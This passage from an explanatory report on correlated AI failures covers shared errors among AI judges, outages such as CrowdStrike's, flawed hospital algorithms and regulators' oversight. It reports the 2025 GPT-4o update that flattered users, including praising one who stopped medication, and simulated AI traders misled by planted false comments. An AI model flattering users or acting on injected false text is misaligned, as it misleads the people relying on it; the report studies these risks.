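which is 2.2 for these nine. However many similar judges joined them, n could never exceed 1/r, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if they had been independent. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more correlated.

Kohli is one of the few researchers to include a human comparison. Panels of people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as the AI panels. Difficult questions explained only 13% to 34% of the AI panels' shortfall in accuracy. However, the comparison favours people because the human majority sets the right answer, so a mistake that most people make isn't counted. Kohli also measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, which would miss questions that are hard only for AI.

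A checker's accuracy may matter more than who made it. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had pairs of openly available models judge whether claims were true, and read each verdict from the model's internal activity. Errors were less correlated in pairs from different families (0.26) than in pairs from the same family (0.36). But both models in a cross-family pair still accepted the same false claim 8.9% of the time, compared with 9.8% for same-family pairs, and this difference reversed when the researchers read the verdicts another way. The rate ranged from 0.5% to 29% across pairs, so choosing accurate models could help much more than choosing unrelated ones.

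### When AI traders share a false story

Ross and colleagues also tested whether correlated behaviour harms a simulated market. The market had one asset, whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. Copies of one AI model traded alongside traders who bought and sold at random. The more AI traders there were, the more closely the price followed the true value. Their similarity helped because they were all right about which way the price should move.

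The researchers then gave every AI trader eight false comments per round, all claiming that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high and telling the traders to use a lower one. In a market of only AI traders, these comments caused the fivefold to sevenfold increase in error described earlier. Only 42% to 68% of trades, depending on the model, moved the price towards the true value, compared with all of them when the comments were neutral.

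The simulation shows how agreement can become a danger instead of an advantage, but it is weak evidence of how likely this is. Real traders rarely all read the same eight comments, and some would profit by betting against the false story. The experiment also didn't include a comparison with human traders, who might have believed the story too. Each market contained only one AI model, so the experiment did not test whether buying different models would help. All three models were misled when tested separately, which suggests it might not help much.

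Markets can also correct an initial consensus, and similar output is not always a sign of similar mistakes. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) simulated a freight market in which AI agents chose carriers. The agents' choices were extremely similar on the first day, but whether they stayed similar depended on how prices, capacities and ratings responded. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) found that coding assistants seem to have made people's code more alike in style in real programming contests, while people's approaches to the problems stayed diverse.

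### Weaknesses that models inherit

Models from different companies may resemble each other because they learned from the same sources. Li, Sarna and Lin, who work for insurers, trained several kinds of model on one set of house prices (*Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, 2025). Every pair had positively correlated errors. Even when each of eight models lacked a different piece of information about the houses, their errors were moderately to strongly correlated.

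Developers also train models on the output of other models, a process called *distillation*. It is a cheap way to pass on abilities, but it can also pass on weaknesses. In *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) asked how many different attacks it would take to make most of a group of models fail. If one attack works on nearly all of them, the group is fragile even if the models look quite different.

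Training 20 varied image classifiers on one teacher model's labels for handwritten digits substantially reduced the number of attacks needed to fool 85% of the group, although each classifier by itself was about as easy to fool as before. Groups of language models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 or Claude were also easier to attack together than the models they started from.

These experiments assume an attacker with full access to the models, which outsiders don't have for most commercial systems. They also test deliberate attacks, and models that share a weakness to attack don't necessarily make the same errors in ordinary work. But the experiments show how two tools with different names can derive from the same model without the buyer knowing.

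### Whether AI errors spread to human forecasts

If people copy their AI tools' mistakes, human judgment becomes less independent too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) looked for this effect on Metaculus, a forecasting website. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each forecast 568 questions whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which would make the three models equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters.

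The 0.77 correlation probably exaggerates how much weakness the models share. Suppose two forecasters both correctly give an event a 70% chance. Both will be 30 points too low if it happens and 70 points too high if it doesn't, so their errors are identical even though neither made a mistake. Spiro compares the 0.77 with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among people in earlier research, but a fair test would use the same questions for both. All three models overestimated how often the answer would be yes, by 7 to 14 points on average, which is better evidence of a shared mistake.

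Spiro then took 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The human forecasts moved towards both the AI models' predictions and the actual outcomes, as forecasts should move towards outcomes when news arrives. After allowing for the movement towards outcomes, Spiro found no significant AI influence. For every 10 points by which the AI differed from the human forecast, people moved an estimated 0.2 points towards it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 points away to 0.7 points towards.

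This negative result is weak evidence. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Spiro also compared the models' predictions with later human forecasts from as early as February 2023, when few people had used ChatGPT for long and those models did not exist yet. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually good. Their combined forecasts had about half the error score of the best AI model, so they had little reason to copy it.

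In another negative result, Spiro found that people tended to be wrong about the same topics as the AI models before ChatGPT (a correlation of 0.87), but not afterwards. With only five topics, the change could easily be due to chance. Still, the earlier resemblance fits the idea that models learned human biases from human writing. If so, an AI tool may be a poor check on the mistakes its user is most likely to make, even if the user never copies its answers.

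### What suppliers would have to disclose

Almost all these measurements come from tests and simulations, because nobody outside the companies can see which deployed systems fail on the same cases, or work it out from accuracy scores alone.

Goel and colleagues want developers to publish a model's score and its answer to every test question, so that anyone could calculate how much models' mistakes overlap. Kim and colleagues want leaderboards to track this overlap continuously. They add that New York City already requires companies to audit hiring algorithms, but researchers have hardly studied the correlation between different firms' algorithms. Ross and colleagues suggest requiring companies to disclose where their models come from and auditing how whole groups of models behave.

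A useful disclosure for a contract-checking tool would name the base model and its version, any model whose output helped train it, and the outside sources the tool consults, such as a company register. A regulator would also need to know how many customers rely on each of these, which no single customer can find out. Suppliers may resist because some of this information is commercially valuable. Firms have little reason to insist on disclosure, since each gains by choosing the most accurate tool even if everyone else has chosen it too, as in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model.

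A buyer can detect some shared mistakes without the supplier's help or an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues describe asking two models about a statement and its opposite, such as "this contract caps the supplier's liability" and "this contract does not cap it". If both models accept both statements, they must share a mistake. The check misses cases where both models confidently accept the wrong statement and reject the right one, and models trained to be consistent make mostly that kind of error.

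The legal department could find some of those by running its planted errors through both tools and counting the misses they have in common.

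## Joint failures in deployed systems

Benchmarks and planted errors can show how AI systems might fail together, but systems in everyday use have already done so in two ways. In a *failure of availability*, a service stops working for everyone who relies on it. In a *failure of judgement*, it keeps running but makes the same kind of mistake wherever people use it.

Suppose forty companies, each with a thousand contracts a year, use the same drafting tool. If the tool goes down for two working days, about 320 contracts are late, and everyone knows why. If it instead leaves the liability cap out of 2% of contracts for eighteen months, the companies sign 1,200 defective contracts on time, perhaps without anyone noticing.

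### One update, 8.5 million computers

The best-documented failure of availability came from security software, not from an AI model's decisions. On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike sent a file of threat-detection settings to Windows computers running its Falcon software. Computers that loaded the file crashed, and many crashed again whenever they restarted. Microsoft estimated that the file affected 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of those affected belonged to airlines, banks and hospitals.

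CrowdStrike explained the fault in a root-cause analysis that August. The new settings were designed for 21 input values, but the program on each computer supplied only 20. Earlier files had accepted any value for the 21st, so the program never had to read it. The July file required a specific value, so the program tried to read past the end of its list and crashed. CrowdStrike's validator, which was supposed to reject bad files, failed to catch the error because it was also written as if the program would supply 21 values.

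CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but this didn't help most of the machines that had already crashed. Technicians often had to start each one in recovery mode and delete the file by hand. If all 8.5 million machines had needed 15 minutes each, the repairs would have taken about 2.1 million hours of work. Every affected organisation needed technicians on the same day, much like the companies in the earlier example that all needed emergency lawyers at once.

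Some organisations coped much better than others. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, partly because its crew-scheduling system couldn't catch up, and estimated its losses at $500 million. Other American airlines recovered sooner. In England, many family doctors lost access to their appointment and records system and went back to paper.

Tully and colleagues (2025) looked for disruption at 2,232 American hospitals by checking which of their internet-facing services had stopped responding. They found outages at 759 of the hospitals (34%). At least 239 of the 1,098 services that went down dealt directly with patients. CrowdStrike disputed the findings because the researchers had not confirmed that the affected networks ran its software. The researchers also couldn't tell whether any patients were harmed.

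CrowdStrike now releases such updates in stages, so a bad file should crash a few machines before it reaches the rest. But AI is giving security companies more reason to hurry. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warns that AI models can find and exploit software flaws quickly, so firms will have to install more patches in less time. In its worst-case scenario, firms take emergency action before anyone has properly tested the patches, and suppliers can't help all their affected clients at once.

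### Three AI services fail on the same day

On September 3, 2026, three of the best-known AI services had problems at overlapping times. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* gives the companies' own accounts.

| Company | Problems began (UTC) | What the company reported |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About 13:23 | Errors in several Claude models, from an "infrastructure issue" that it later fixed |
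| xAI | 13:30 | Grok models down on the web, in apps and for business customers |
| OpenAI | Shortly before 15:00 | Errors in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex |

Some users also complained about Google's Gemini, but Google acknowledged no incident. None of the companies identified a common cause. The public status pages of Microsoft Azure, Amazon Web Services and Cloudflare, which many internet companies rely on, showed no major failure at the time. CircleID concludes that the timing may have been a coincidence or the services may share a dependency that those pages don't cover.

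A coincidence is more plausible the more often each service has trouble. If three services each have problems 1% of the time, independently, all three will have them together for about one hour every 114 years. At 5% each, it will be about one hour every year. Problems may also cluster in working hours, when demand is high and engineers make changes, which would make an overlap more likely. Customers who lose one service may switch to a rival and overload it, but nobody has shown that this happened on September 3.

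Rival AI services have failed from a shared cause before. On November 18, 2025, a fault at Cloudflare disrupted both ChatGPT and Claude. According to Cloudflare's post-mortem, a change to a database's permissions doubled the size of a file that its bot-detection model uses. The file then exceeded a fixed limit, and the software that read it crashed. Cloudflare's status page, which ran on separate infrastructure, went down at about the same time by coincidence, which led some of the company's engineers to suspect an attack. That coincidence is a good reason not to assume that the September outages had a common cause.

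There is little public evidence of what organisations lost in the September outages. *Vibe coders faced with frontier AI outage* (Lyon, 2026) reports that 15 OpenAI services had problems and quotes a programmer complaining that almost no coding model was left. Cursor, a coding tool that offers models from several companies, reported degraded service for xAI's Grok models and for its own cloud agents and review agents. A software team could therefore have lost an automated check because of a fault at xAI, even if the team had never dealt with xAI directly.

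Outages can also reveal how much people depend on a service. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, cites a working paper on ChatGPT outages and stock trading in its report *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025). In that paper, Cheng, Lin and Zhao found that outages were associated with changes in trading volume, in how much returns varied, and in the gap between buying and selling prices. This suggests that enough investors were using ChatGPT for its absence to show up in market data, though not that the outages did any harm.

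The Claude and ChatGPT failures on September 3 give the legal department a reason to doubt that a second AI supplier is a sufficient backup. Even if the failures were unrelated, a company that used Claude and kept ChatGPT in reserve might have had trouble with both that afternoon.

### One flawed score in many hospitals

Epic's sepsis model, which missed two thirds of cases and was used by hundreds of American hospitals, is an early example of a shared failure of judgement. Wong and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, 2021).

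Epic had reported an *area under the curve* of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model, but Wong and colleagues found 0.63. This measure is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. The model raised an alert in 18% of stays, and only about one in eight of those patients had sepsis. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, it flagged only 183 whom doctors had not promptly treated with antibiotics, the group for whom an alert would have been most useful.

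The study covered one health system, so it doesn't show that the model did equally badly everywhere. When Lyons and colleagues (2023) tested the model at nine hospitals in another network, the area under the curve ranged from 0.55 to 0.73. A shared model can be nearly useless in one hospital and moderately good in another, so a hospital can't rely on another hospital's audit. Epic later changed the model and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data.

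Neither study measured how many patients the model harmed. Doctors and nurses were still looking for sepsis themselves, and they treated many of the patients the model missed. The harm would have been greater if staff had taken the lack of an alert as reassurance, as the students in Skitka's flight experiment seem to have done.

Hospitals that buy from different suppliers can still share a flaw if the suppliers all made the same design choice. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, examined a widely used program that selects patients for extra care. The program predicted each patient's cost and used it as a measure of need. But hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care. The program therefore gave Black patients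 lower risk scores than their health warranted.

At the score that automatically qualified people for the extra-care programme, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing this disparity would raise the Black share of those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. The software predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so a hospital that checked only the accuracy of those predictions would have missed the disparity.

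The industry estimated that programs of this kind, including the one in the study, were applied to about 200 million Americans a year. Predicting cost was a common approach, so a hospital that switched suppliers might have bought the same bias again. The repair was fairly simple once someone had found the problem. The researchers worked with the developer to make the program predict a mixture of health and cost, which reduced their measure of bias by 84%.

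### A chatbot that flattered everyone

People sometimes notice a failure of judgement quickly, as they did after OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025. The update made the model *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In one widely shared example, the model praised a user who claimed to have stopped taking their medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28 and finished about a day later.

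In a post-mortem, OpenAI said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought this had weakened the main signal that limited sycophancy. Mitchell and colleagues describe a similar danger, in which training on people's approval produces answers that are easy to approve of.

OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update looked good, and the users who tried it in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the other results and released the update. None of the tests it used to make that decision specifically measured sycophancy.

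ChatGPT had roughly 500 million weekly users at the time. Users spotted the change within days because it was obvious, they could compare the answers with those of the week before, and many of them posted examples online. A missing liability cap is harder to notice because none of these conditions apply to it. OpenAI also controlled the only copy of the model that mattered, so it could undo the change for everyone, much as Waymo could pause its freeway rides in every city.

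### The Workday lawsuit

Many employers use software from the American company Workday to handle job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than a hundred jobs through it and was turned down each time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. In 2023 he sued Workday, arguing that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday denies this and says its customers make the hiring decisions.

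In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday may have acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 she preliminarily certified the age claim as a collective action, which allows other applicants aged 40 or over to join. Workday had objected that its customers use the tools in different ways, but the judge thought the applicants still shared the question of whether Workday's system for recommending candidates disadvantaged older people.

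Neither ruling decided whether the tools discriminate, so the case is not yet evidence of a joint failure, but it does show how large one could be. Workday told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software during the relevant period. Many of those decisions presumably involved no AI recommendation, and employers reject most applicants for any job anyway.

The case also shows how hard it is for one applicant to find out why they were rejected. A person with a hundred rejections can't tell whether a hundred employers each preferred someone else or one tool gave them a low score every time. A court can make the supplier hand over data that would settle the question, but only years after the rejections.

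### What financial authorities can see

Shared errors could spread quickly through financial markets. Authorities have found little sign of this, but they have few ways to detect it.

The Financial Stability Board surveyed its members in early 2025 and received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Many respondents asked firms about outside AI suppliers, but few collected data on whether AI makes firms' decisions more alike. Fewer than half gathered AI data every year, and none did so more often.

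The board explains that no direct measure of the problem is available, such as stress-test results or data on how AI models interact. It suggests three indirect ones:

- *Shared models.* Authorities can count how many firms use each widely used model or source of training data.
- *Market data.* They can test whether prices in a market move together more, or vary more, as firms there adopt AI.
- *Autonomy.* They can ask how far firms let AI trade or lend without a person's involvement.

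All three could mislead. Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so counting the users of each model would understate the overlap. Prices can move together for many reasons besides AI, and the board warns that cause and effect are hard to establish.

Even counting how many firms use the same model is difficult, because some firms report a modified third-party model as third-party and others report it as their own. If forty banks each adapt the same model and report the result as their own, a regulator will see forty separate models.

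The best figures in the board's report come from a British survey. In 2024, the three suppliers of AI models that firms named most often accounted for 44% of all mentions, up from 18% in 2022. Outside companies supplied a third of AI uses, up from 17%. But firms rated only about 16% of these outside systems as highly important to their business, so presumably many of them could fail without serious consequences.

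The Financial Stability Board found "still little empirical evidence" that correlations caused by AI affect markets, but few authorities were looking, so this is only weak evidence that the effect is absent. How firms use AI is better evidence. The Bank of England reported in July 2026 that trading firms mainly use their more autonomous AI for research, coding, surveillance and other lower-risk tasks, rather than letting it trade on its own. If so, AI can't yet be causing much herding, in which many traders buy or sell together.

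The Bank of England considers such risks "less immediate" than cyber-attacks, and in some cases more speculative. But it expects that firms may rely more directly on AI for trading if AI starts to beat older models in tests, and that this could make firms' behaviour more correlated.

The Bank is preparing for both types of joint failure. For availability, it is adding AI scenarios to the cyber and operational tests it runs with financial firms, and it expects these to give more weight to disruption that hits many firms at once. For judgement, it is working with the Bank for International Settlements on Project Logos, a simulated market with language models as portfolio managers. Like the simulations by Ross and colleagues, the project could show how herding might start, but not how likely it is in a real market.

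### Guidance for one firm at a time

In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) set out twelve voluntary practices for financial firms. The tenth concerns human oversight, and the twelfth concerns outside suppliers, including the risk that many services depend on a few of them. The board released the final version in October, with more on AI agents and suppliers. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) notes that the board's document also lists deskilling among the risks.

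These twelve practices should help a bank manage its own risks, but a bank could follow them all and still not know how many competitors would make the same mistake on the same day. Better Markets, an American group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, criticised the board's June draft for treating correlated behaviour mainly as a by-product of shared suppliers. It also argued that firms have little incentive to manage a risk whose harm falls mostly on others. In its *Response to Consultation*, AI Standards Lab also objected to treating concentration only as a supply-chain problem.

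In its *Response to Consultation*, the consultancy MSP Advisory accepted that the draft covered herding in markets, but pointed out that firms' risk controls could also fail together. Banks that use similar AI to check their models may all miss the same fault, even if the models are quite different. The argument is plausible because AI judges share many errors in tests, but it is not evidence that banks' controls have failed this way.

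The Financial Stability Board (2026) said when it published the draft that it had not designed the practices for the newest risks from frontier models, though some of them would help. In August its chair, Andrew Bailey, told G20 finance ministers that the most immediate worry was the effect of these models on cyber risk. He also wanted common service providers to be more resilient, according to the board's summary of his letter (Financial Stability Board, 2026).

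### Models that companies download

A company can avoid some outages by downloading an *open-weight* model and running it on its own computers. Developers of these models publish the learned numbers that determine how the models behave. The Financial Stability Board notes that such models can reduce dependence on particular suppliers. The September outages wouldn't have affected a company with its own copy of a model, unless its other software relied on the services that failed.

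Downloading a model does not prevent shared failures of judgement, because every copy starts with the same weaknesses. It can also make them harder to fix. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update from all of ChatGPT in about a day, but nobody can withdraw a model that thousands of companies have copied. Each company has to learn of the fault, realise that it affects a product it uses, and replace the model. The board points out that firms often use pre-trained models without a formal contract, so they may have no supplier obliged to warn them.

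On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. As The Record described the report that month in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, start-ups and large companies are adopting these models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise. The report's examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor. The chairs call the trend a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models.

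Their report is evidence that many companies are coming to depend on the same few models, but not that those models have caused a joint failure. Replacing Chinese models with American ones would address the chairs' worry about China, but companies' errors would be no more independent if everyone moved to the same American model.

Removing a flaw from widely shared software can take years. In December 2021, researchers disclosed a serious flaw in Log4j, a small, free program for keeping records of what other software does. Developers had built it into so many products that organisations often didn't know they had it. The US Cyber Safety Review Board reported that one federal department spent 33,000 hours dealing with the flaw, and the Board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer. Anyone could test a copy of Log4j for the flaw, but it is much harder to tell whether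 a modified AI model has kept a weakness in judgement from the model it came from.

### How strong the evidence is

There is strong evidence that one faulty component can stop many organisations at once. CrowdStrike and Cloudflare each traced the cause of their own failure step by step, and the CrowdStrike failure had large, well-documented effects. The evidence about AI services is weaker. Several have failed at the same time, once from a known shared cause, but nobody has documented serious harm to the organisations that use them.

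Good evidence shows that a single flawed model or design choice can reach many organisations and go unnoticed for years. The two hospital algorithms are the clearest cases, although researchers measured the algorithms' errors much better than the harm to patients. There is no comparably well-documented case of AI models from different companies making the same harmful mistake across many workplaces. The evidence for that danger still comes from benchmarks and simulations.

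Failures of judgement probably go undetected more often than outages do. An outage produces complaints and error logs within minutes, but researchers found the bias in the health-risk program only because they had both its scores and the patients' medical records, which few outsiders can get.

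## Whether organisations keep enough skill and independent checking in reserve

When the CrowdStrike failure cut English family doctors off from their records system, many went back to paper. Similarly, a legal department whose checking tool fails can go back to manual review only if its lawyers can still find errors without the tool and there are enough of them to read every contract. In *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, Gan and Gan (2026) use a mathematical model to work out how much of this skill an organisation would choose to keep as its tools improve.

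### Why a better tool makes skill less worth keeping

In the model, an organisation has to catch a specified kind of error. It can rely on what anyone would notice without special training, what skilled staff notice, and what an automated checker reports. The checker sometimes stops working. Staff lose 15% of their skill each period unless they practise or train, and both cost money. Practice is expensive because staff do work by hand that AI would do faster.

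Gan and Gan give each source of evidence a number and add the numbers up. The share of errors that the organisation catches is

Φ(√(untrained evidence + skill + checker) − 1.645)

Here Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which turns any number into a probability, and the value 1.645 keeps false alarms at 5% of sound work. Untrained evidence counts for 0.25, the weakest checker for 2.25 and the strongest for 16. The table applies the formula to staff with no special skill and to staff whose skill counts for 5.

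| | Errors caught without skilled staff | Errors caught with skilled staff | Gain from skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak checker, working | 47.5% | 86.3% | 38.8 points |
| Strong checker, working | 99.1% | 99.8% | 0.7 points |
| Checker out of service | 12.6% | 74.1% | 61.5 points |

Staff skill is very useful when the checker is down but adds almost nothing while a strong checker is working. In Gan and Gan's illustration, where the checker is out of service a fifth of the time, skilled staff raise the average share of errors caught by 43 percentage points with the weak checker but by only 13 with the strong one. An organisation that upgrades its checker therefore gains less from each hour of training and has a reason to buy less of it.

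Gan and Gan calculated how much skill an organisation would keep if it minimised the combined cost of practice, training and missed errors. They assumed that the organisation foresees that its skills will fade and pays for all the harm its errors cause. The table shows what happens when the checker fails after working for a long time.

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Caught while the checker works | Caught when it first fails | Caught ten periods later |
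|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strongest | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

With the strongest checker, the organisation's experts end up catching only slightly more errors than untrained people, who would catch 12.6%. The organisation starts rebuilding the experts' skill as soon as the checker fails, so most of the gap closes within ten periods.

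All these figures come from a simulation whose settings Gan and Gan chose rather than estimated from real workplaces. A commercial tool out of service a fifth of the time would be unusually unreliable. If interruptions were rarer, the organisation would have even less reason to keep its skill, but it would also need that skill less often.

The strongest checker is still the best choice on average. Over a long simulated history, an organisation using it misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for one using the weakest checker, although it misses more during interruptions (41.3% against 23.0%). Its total cost is also less than half as high. A company that chose a poor tool to maintain its lawyers' skills would let through about 70% more errors. This comparison assumes that errors are equally common whether or not the checker is working. It would be too favourable to the strong checker if,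 for example, software updates often disabled the checker and introduced new bugs at the same time.

The main result also depends on staff and the checker being substitutes. In the model, they are always substitutes if staff wrongly flag more than about 2.3% of sound work, or if the checker can catch at least half of the errors without skilled staff. But some real tools make experts more useful. For example, a tool might flag an unusual clause and leave an experienced lawyer to judge whether it matters.

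Nobody has yet shown that better checkers cause organisations to lose skill in this way. Gan and Gan acknowledge that the colonoscopy study and the research on pilots found weaker unaided performance but did not isolate the reason. They propose giving a checking tool to teams in random order and regularly testing everyone without it. Some teams, also chosen at random, would get extra training to test whether it can replace the lost practice.

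### What a minimum standard would cost

An organisation that minimises its average cost can still do very badly when its checker fails. It could instead set a minimum level of skill, such as enough to always catch half of the errors without the checker. In the illustration, this minimum adds no cost with the two weaker checkers, because the organisation already keeps enough skill to meet it.

| Checker | Cost per period | Cost with the 50% minimum |
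|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 1.835 | 1.835 |
| Middle | 1.203 | 1.203 |
| Strongest | 0.701 | 0.807 |

The units are arbitrary, and all three organisations start with the same skill. The minimum raises the cost of using the strongest checker by about 15%, but the total is still a third lower than with the middle checker. In this example, an organisation can afford both an excellent tool and a decent fallback, but it has no financial reason to pay for the fallback unless someone insists.

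Organisations have even less reason to keep skill if other people bear most of the harm. With the middle checker, an organisation that bears only 30% of the harm keeps less than a quarter as much skill as one that bears it all, and catches 23% of errors instead of 50% when the checker fails. One that bears less than 3.4% never invests in skill at all. Robodebt may be a real example, because the people the Australian government wrongly pursued bore much of the harm. Legal liability could make organisations bear more of the harm they cause. But liability alone would not be enough, because the organisation with the strongest checker falls far short of the 50% minimum even when it bears all the harm.

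A supplier's average uptime is a poor guide to how much skill to keep. A tool that fails for an hour every day has about the same uptime as one that fails for two weeks every year. People can wait out an hour, but during a two-week failure someone has to read the contracts that come in. A minimum standard also saves organisations from having to estimate how likely a long failure is, which few have enough experience to do.

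### Training that comes too late

A department might plan to retrain its lawyers if it ever loses its tool. Suppose it needs a skill level of 1 to meet its minimum standard, loses 10% of its skill each quarter, and has to wait four quarters before new training helps. If it has exactly 1 when the tool fails, its skill will be 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729 in the next three quarters. To have 1 in the last of them, it must start with

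1 ÷ 0.9³ = 1.372

The required reserve grows quickly as training takes longer. If new training took ten quarters to help, the department would need to start with about 2.58. These rates are only illustrative, and Gan and Gan want each organisation to measure how fast its own staff lose their checking skill.

The department needs less if it already has trainees. If enough of them finish each quarter to add 0.1, a starting level of 1 is enough. It also needs less if it can hire experienced lawyers quickly, or if reading contracts by hand during the failure restores the lawyers' skill. If the tool comes back after two days, nobody's skill has time to fade, so the department only has to meet its standard on the first day. The calculation matters most when the tool is lost for a long time, such as after a supplier's bankruptcy or the withdrawal of a tool that makes dangerous mistakes.

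### Accepting more false alarms

A department without its tool can also catch more errors by being more cautious and flagging more work. In the illustration, staff who catch 50% of errors while wrongly flagging 5% of sound work would catch 78.9% if they were willing to wrongly flag 20% of it. For the organisation with the strongest checker, the same change would raise the share of errors caught when the checker first fails from 21.5% to 50.6%, without any training.

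Allowing more false alarms would add work when the department is least able to handle it. For every 100 sound contracts, the lawyers would hold up 20 instead of 5, and somebody would have to look into each one. But maintaining enough skill to avoid this extra work in a rare emergency may be a greater burden. To catch 90% of errors without the checker, staff need a skill level of 8.31 if they can flag only 5% of sound work, and about half that (4.26) if they can flag 20%.

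The department could even stop signing contracts until the tool is working again. If a short delay does little harm, the department needs hardly any staff in reserve to cover a short outage. A hospital can likewise postpone a routine screening, but not an emergency scan.

### Measuring skill with planted errors

Planted errors can show how much skill an organisation has left. The test also has to include sound work, because a lawyer who rejected every contract would catch every error. Gan and Gan use a standard measure from psychology that takes both into account:

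d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of sound work flagged)

Here z is the inverse of Φ, so z(50%) is 0 and z(5%) is −1.645. A lawyer who catches half of the planted errors and flags 5% of the sound contracts has a d′ of 1.645. Its square, 2.71, is the lawyer's total evidence on the model's scale. If the same lawyer catches 91.1% of the errors with the tool and still flags 5% of the sound contracts, d′ rises to 2.993 and its square to 8.96, so the tool has added 6.25.

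The manager can then score the tool by itself on the same contracts. If it also gets 6.25, the lawyer is making full use of it. If it gets 9 but adds only 6.25, the lawyer and the tool may be picking up the same things, or the lawyer may be deferring to the tool and ignoring their own doubts. A tool that only reports pass or fail will also appear to add less, because the lawyer can't see how confident it was. Scoring the tool regularly on new contracts can also show that it has got worse, for instance because suppliers have started using clauses it handles badly.

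These tests need many cases. With 100 faulty and 100 sound contracts, the standard error of d′ is about 0.25. That is precise enough to tell this lawyer from one who would catch 90% of errors unaided, but not to detect the skill the lawyer might lose in one period. At half an hour per contract, the test would take 100 hours, though the lawyer would also get practice from it. A large department could spread the work by testing many lawyers on a few contracts each.

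A good score shows only that people can find the kinds of errors the testers thought to plant. The test contracts should also resemble those the lawyers would face if the tool failed. If the tool is most likely to fail on unfamiliar deals, a test with routine contracts will make the reserve look better than it is.

Someone other than the lawyer on duty has to run such tests and act on the results. Gaube and colleagues call this kind of work systemic oversight. The people who do it watch performance over days or weeks rather than correcting single outputs, and they can change the AI, the task or the way people work.

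### Practice rules for reactor operators and pilots

Some industries already require people to keep skills that they rarely need. American nuclear reactor operators have some of the most detailed rules, set out in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Operators' Licenses* (1987) and its later amendments:

- *Practice.* An operator at a power reactor must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every calendar quarter.
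- *Return.* An operator who falls short must work at least 40 hours under supervision, including a full tour of the plant, before resuming the job.
- *Tests.* Every operator must pass an operating test each year, as well as periodic written exams.
- *Rare events.* Operators must practise some emergencies every year, such as a loss of coolant or electrical power. They practise others every two years, including a malfunction of an automatic control system that affects the nuclear reaction. They can use a simulator.

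The minimum number of shifts might do little by itself, because an operator can spend a quiet shift watching an automated plant run normally, and Bainbridge would have expected them to learn little from that. The simulated emergencies and annual tests are closer to what someone overseeing AI needs. A similar rule for the legal department might require each lawyer to read some contracts without the tool every quarter, pass a yearly test with planted errors, and work under supervision after a long absence. Gan and Gan would base the minimum on how many errors people must be able to catch, not on hours worked.

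Airline pilots can't serve on a flight crew unless they have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft in the previous 90 days. This rule helps them keep up the physical skill of landing, but it doesn't ensure that they can diagnose a failed instrument, a skill that tends to fade faster.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first relied on advice to get pilots to fly by hand more often. After an analysis of flight data found more errors in manual flying, the FAA's *Manual Flight Operations* (2013) encouraged airlines to give pilots chances to fly manually in training and on normal flights with a low workload. It warned that constant use of automation could make pilots slower to recover an aircraft in trouble.

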